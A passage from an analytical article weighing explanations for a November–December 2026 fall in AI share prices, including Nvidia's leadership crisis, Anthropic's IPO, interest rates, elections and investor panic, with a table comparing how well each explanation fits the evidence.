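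The rebound on 23 November suggests that they did spread. After Huang's return, CoreWeave rose by 22%, Micron by about 19% and Oracle by 12%, and the Nasdaq recovered nearly 60% of the previous week's loss. Share prices were already set to rise before the announcement, and Oracle had its own good news, so his return doesn't explain all of the gains. Still, the timing is better evidence of a cause than any we have for the other explanations.

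Croucher argues that one company's crisis can't explain such a broad fall, and points to high borrowing costs instead. The two explanations may be connected, because if Nvidia was helping its customers to borrow, a threat to Nvidia also threatened their financing.

### Anthropic's share sale and panic

Anthropic went public on 19 November at $83 a share, in the largest initial public offering ever. An offering that large could lower the prices of other AI shares, because investors may sell what they already own to buy the new shares. If this caused the fall, the selling should have eased once the offering was over.

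Some investors had hoped a successful sale of Anthropic's shares would end the gloom. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达暴跌14%，Anthropic IPO次日险破发，AI交易雪崩，纳指跌超5%* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news service, quotes Chuck Carlson of Horizon Investment Services, who had expected something like that. Instead, the Nasdaq fell by 5.3% on 20 November, the day after the sale. Anthropic's shares reached $115.10 on the first day and closed about 17% above the offer price, then fell by 8.5% the next day to $88.91. The disappointment may have encouraged people to sell, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the news about Nvidia on the same day.

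The technology analyst Dan Ives blamed the fall on a panic made worse by a "perfect storm" of bad news. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing, rose from 19 to 38.5 in the week to 20 November. Many investors had bought the same AI shares, and when some had to sell, they lowered the price for everybody else. This can turn modest bad news into a large fall.

Panic also helps to explain the sharp rebound, but if it were the whole explanation, prices should have recovered once people calmed down. The Nasdaq was still 12% below its record on 4 December, two weeks after the low, although David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management had compared the fall to a "mild cold" that would be over in a week or two.

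### How the explanations compare

If investors had come to expect a longer lag, profit forecasts should have moved to later years, and companies with the most distant profits should have fallen most. The other causes should have left different traces:

| Explanation | What one would expect | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later gains from AI | Profit forecasts move to later years, and shares with distant profits fall most | Nvidia raised its 2027 forecast. Anthropic fell less than Nvidia on 20 November. OpenAI missed its target in December | Possible for October, weak for November, partial for 4 December |
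| Higher interest rates | AI shares fall as yields rise, along with other shares that depend on distant profits | Yields fell on 20 November and 4 December | Plausible for October, poor for the later falls |
| Elections | Neoclouds and chipmakers fall, hyperscalers much less | This happened in the week of the election | Strong for that week only |
| Nvidia's crisis | Nvidia and its customers fall, then recover if Huang returns | Both happened | Strong for 20–23 November |
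| Anthropic's share sale | Other AI shares fall before the sale and recover after it | AI shares fell steeply the day after it | Weak |
| Panic | Sudden falls that soon reverse | About a third of the fall had reversed by 4 December | Explains the speed better than the whole fall |

The relative sizes of the falls in share prices on 20 November fit the lag explanation particularly poorly. Anthropic is probably the listed company whose price most clearly depends on profits far in the future, but it fell by only 8.5%. CoreWeave fell by 12%, and Nvidia, which already makes enormous profits, fell by 14%. However, Anthropic had been trading for only a day, so its price may have been unusually erratic.

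A lag could also make chipmakers' shares fall sharply if their customers responded by cutting orders. The fund managers who expected a spending cut may have been thinking along these lines. A company with large profits today could then be more exposed than one whose profits were always going to be distant, because its current sales depend on what other companies hope to gain later. This reconciles the lag explanation with the evidence of 20 November but makes it harder to test, since it can then account for either kind of company falling more.

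Interest rates affected all companies, whereas most of the news was about AI. Health-care and consumer-staples shares rose during the plunge of 20 November, and on 4 December more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, even though the index lost about 1.5%. The causes of those two falls therefore mostly concerned AI companies or their financing, not the American economy in general.

### What share prices can't separate

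Later profits, smaller profits and a higher required return all lower a share price, so a fall in price alone doesn't show which one caused it. The ECB's warnings covered all three. In its review, the ECB said markets were vulnerable to disappointing news about the "rate and form" of AI adoption, and it also raised concerns about tighter financing. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) quotes the ECB's warning that a change in the AI narrative could cause an abrupt repricing. The ECB published the review on 18 November, two days before the largest fall of that week, but the timing isn't evidence of which danger came true.

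The causes also affect one another. A moratorium on data centres delays the suppliers' profits even if their customers are ready to use AI, and investors who fear a long lag will react more strongly to the news. Higher interest rates matter more to a company that has to borrow for five years rather than two. An analyst therefore can't simply assign 6 percentage points of the 18% fall to the lag, 6 to interest rates and 6 to everything else.

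Most explanations of particular days come from strategists and journalists who already knew which way prices had moved. On 20 November they could choose from Anthropic, Huang, the regulator's investigation, the Federal Reserve and the elections, and with that list they could have plausibly explained almost any fall. The rebound of 23 November and SoftBank's reversal on 4 December are more informative because share prices moved soon after a particular piece of news.

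A better test of the lag explanation would compare the profit forecasts analysts made in September with those they made in December for the same years. If investors had learned that the gains would be late, forecasts for 2027 and 2028 should have fallen while those for the 2030s held up. If they had decided that the gains would be small, forecasts for every year should have fallen. If forecasts barely changed, the fall in share prices must have come mainly from a higher discount rate or from selling that had little to do with profits. But published forecasts rarely reach far into the 2030s, and much of the AI developers' value depends on profits in those years.
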